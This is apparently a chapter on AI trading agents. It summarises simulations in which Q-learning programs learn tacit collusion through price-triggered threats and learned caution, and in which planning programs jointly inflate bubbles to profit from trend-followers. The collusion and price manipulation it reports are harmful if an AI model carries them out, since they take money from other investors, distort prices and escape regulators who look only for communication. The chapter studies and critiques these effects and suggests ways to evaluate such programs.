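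Giving agents different evidence is a more direct remedy, since they then have separate reasons for their conclusions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving each agent its own part of the evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions during discussion than giving them all the same material. It also cites a study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one. Dividing the evidence has a drawback for a trading firm, because an agent that sees only part of the news may miss the item that matters most. Competing firms also have no reason to divide public news among themselves, so their agents may still all read the same misleading report.

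## Trading algorithms that learn to stop competing

In most of the markets described so far, a trader's profits shrank as rivals adapted. But if all the traders learn to compete less hard, they can all earn more at the expense of the people they trade with. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simple learning programs reached this outcome in a simulated market, even though the programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

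### The simulated market

In each period, a new asset trades once and then pays out its value, much like an option about to expire. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders know the value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. The main experiments have two, both learning programs.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for example because they need cash.
- Long-term investors ignore news about the value. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
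- A market maker sees the total orders of the informed and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the value it infers from the orders.

Suppose such assets are worth $100 on average, this one is worth $112, and each unit the informed traders buy raises the price by $1. Without noise, the results would be as follows.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
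|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 | 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |

Each trader buys four units in the Nash equilibrium but would buy three in a cartel. If B buys three, A can earn $2 more by buying four, which costs B $3. In a single period, both traders would therefore compete and buy four.

### How the algorithms learn

The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every possible state. A state consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 states and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. In each period:

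1. The program looks up the current state. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. Random choices become rarer as training goes on.
2. The market maker sets the price, and the program makes a profit or loss.
3. Once the next state is known, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × highest estimate in the next state)

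The 0.95 makes later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones. If the old estimate is 300, the profit is 20 and the highest estimate in the next state is 320, the new estimate is 300.24. The program has no model of the market, and its only information about its rival comes from prices and profits.

### Threats triggered by prices

When there was little noise and long-term investors had a large presence, the programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar arrangement among firms in 1984. In the example, a trader that buys four units instead of three gains $2 immediately. If both traders then compete for two periods, it loses $2 in each, or about $3.70 in total after discounting, so buying the extra unit leaves it worse off.

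The programs reached this pattern by trial and error rather than by reasoning about it. Early in training, aggressive orders earned the most because the rival was trading at random. Once both programs traded aggressively, profits fell, and so did the estimates for aggressive orders. Eventually, cautious orders had higher estimates than aggressive ones after moderate price moves. Cautious trading by both programs kept price moves moderate, so these conditions kept recurring and the estimates for cautious orders rose further. After large price moves, aggressive orders still had the highest estimates.

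Two tests support this explanation. When Dou and colleagues moved the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders, the programs did not react to a very small shock. After larger shocks, both traded more aggressively for the next two periods, though less so in the second. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' information, the extra profits disappeared.

The threats work only if the price reveals how much the informed traders have bought or sold. Heavy noise hides this, and so does a shortage of long-term investors. When these investors are scarce, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so informed traders keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise. Reducing the noise doesn't help in that case, because they trade less too.

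### Caution learned from bad luck

In these noisier or less revealing markets, the programs still earned more than competitive traders would, but this time because they underestimated the profit from larger orders and stopped placing them. Suppose noise traders push the price up by $3 just as the programs are buying. This costs a program $12 if it buys four units and $9 if it buys three. After a few such losses, its profit estimate for the larger order may fall so low that it stops placing that order and never corrects the estimate. The effect of a lucky run doesn't last as long, because the program keeps placing the order and the estimate comes back down. The trial-and-error programs that withdrew from a fund too readily did so for the same reason.

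Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem, because each new result has a weight of 1%. An estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred times the program used that order, so luck never averages out completely.

When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period, it earned more and its rival earned less. In a quiet market with many long-term investors, both programs then traded aggressively in the next period. In a noisy market, the rival didn't respond, so threats of retaliation couldn't have been sustaining the profits. The researchers call the threats "artificial intelligence" and the learned caution "artificial stupidity".

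| | Threats | Learned caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many long-term investors | Heavy noise, or few long-term investors |
| Effect of more noise on the extra profit | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | Raises it | Little effect |
| Effect of more informed traders | Generally lowers it | Lowers it |

### Profits and price accuracy

Dou and colleagues measure the extra profit as

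(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The score is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the quiet market with many long-term investors, it averaged about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. The percentage is small because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more than two traders who competed fully. In the example, a score of 0.75 means each trader buys 3.5 units and earns $17.50.

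As noise increased, the score fell because threats became harder to sustain, then rose as learned caution replaced them. The paper reports extra profits at every noise level. A later summary by Goldstein (2026) in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes the outcome as collusive only when noise is low or high.

When traders are cautious, prices reflect less of their information and become less accurate. If each trader buys 3.5 units instead of four, the price reaches $107 instead of $108, and its distance from the true value grows from $4 to $5. In the simulations, pricing errors were larger and the market was less liquid when extra profits were higher, whether those profits came from threats or learned caution.

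### Building a bubble together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up with Goldstein and Ji in which the programs can plan ahead. They account for how their current trades will affect later opportunities, while the basic programs only react to past results. The market also includes trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every mispricing.

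When trend-following was strong, the planning programs learned to manipulate the price. After good news, they bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the asset's true value. Trend-followers bought too, and the programs sold to them before the price fell back. The programs could also drive the price too low and profit from its recovery. In *Machine Spirits*, bubbles formed because language models extrapolated rising prices, but here the planning programs had access to the true value and profited from the trend-followers' extrapolation.

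Such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the traders would gain by abandoning it partway through. Suppose two programs hold ten units each, the price has reached $130, the true value is $110, and each unit sold lowers the price by $1. If they sell together, both get about $120 a unit. If one sells everything just before the other, it gets about $125 and the other gets $115, so each gains by selling first. If both expect this, neither has much reason to help build the bubble.

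Punishment is also weak if a program stops cooperating with the others before a large bubble has formed, presumably because it has little profit to lose. Dou reports that the programs overcame both problems with "compounded price-trigger rules", which Goldstein describes as similar to the earlier threats but more complex. These rules made prices more volatile as well as less accurate, so they could do more damage than cautious trading.

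### Whether this is collusion

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the first paper. Brown argues that collusion requires an agreement, and the paper itself says that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than in the competitive equilibrium and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Goldstein adds that the law focuses on communication or intent because people find it hard to coordinate without them. If programs can coordinate without them, a regulator that looks only for messages between firms will miss the collusion.

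This answer is convincing for the threats, which respond to apparent cheating and generate the extra profit. It is less convincing for learned caution, because traders who were just too timid could meet the same definition. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on pricing programs might not call learned caution collusion. The harm to other investors is similar in both cases, but the remedies may differ. Limiting the programs' memory could prevent threats, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make the learning bias worse.

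### Long training among identical programs

The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable policies. At one period per second during US stock-market hours, the shortest of these runs would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500 years. But Dou and colleagues say that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them with real money.

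Simulation makes long training feasible, but a firm's simulator wouldn't normally contain its rivals' actual programs. Two programs that had each learned to cooperate with a copy of themselves might not cooperate with each other, just as laser-tag agents did worse with partners from different training runs.

The programs in the main experiments were also identical. In an earlier version of the paper (March 2025), Dou and colleagues call this similarity "instrumental, though not necessary". They argue that real firms may use similar programs because they build on the same underlying models or buy from the same supplier. In the July version, they report that extra profits persisted across a broad range of learning settings. Giving the programs more information about past trading strengthened the threats, so the result doesn't depend on a very short memory.

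The March version also argues that firms would avoid better algorithms, because if one upgraded, the others would have to follow until nobody earned much. But high-frequency traders faced the same prospect and kept buying faster equipment. A firm that could gain a temporary lead would have a strong reason to upgrade.

Goldstein defends simulations on the grounds that programs, unlike human volunteers, can't tell an experiment from a real market and so won't behave differently in one. But the simulated market may differ from a real one. Its informed traders know each asset's exact value, and its basic conditions stay the same for billions of periods. There are no public data on which firms use which algorithms, so it is hard to check whether real programs behave this way.

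### What profit against a copy shows

The two informed traders can both earn more by trading less, so the game between them is not zero-sum. It becomes zero-sum only when everyone else's gains and losses are counted too. The table shows average results per period in four versions of the market. The market maker roughly broke even in all of them.

| Long-term investors' presence | Noise (standard deviation of orders) | Each program | Long-term investors | Noise traders |
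|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Large | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Large | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Small | 2 | +0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Much of the extra 10% profit depends on how little the rival competes, so a developer who looked only at the programs' profits might mistake it for better trading. The $112 example shows how misleading a test against a copy can be. In the table below, each program always buys the same number of units, and the last column gives its profit against a rival that has learned the best response.

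| Program always buys | Profit against a copy | Profit against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $18.00 | $13.50 |
| 3.5 | $17.50 | $14.88 |
| 4 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 6 | $0 | $18.00 |

The two tests rank the programs in opposite order. A program that buys six units does badly against a copy of itself, because their combined orders push the price to $112. Against a rival that adapts, it would earn $18, because the rival would cut its own order to three.

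Programs that use threats are harder to exploit than these fixed ones because they respond when a rival trades too much. Dou and colleagues' checks suggest that in the quiet market, neither program could have gained by slightly changing its policy. But threats help only if the rival learns from them. A program that switches between three and four units might earn nearly $18 a period against a copy of itself, but it would earn between $15 and $16 against a rival that always buys four. Programs that have only learned to be cautious don't respond when a rival trades aggressively, so they could probably lose more.

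Evaluators could test a trading program better by freezing it after training and then training a new rival against it, as researchers did with KataGo. They should also pair it with programs from separate training runs, and record other investors' losses and the pricing errors. If every informed trader's profit rises while prices become less accurate, the programs have probably started competing less.
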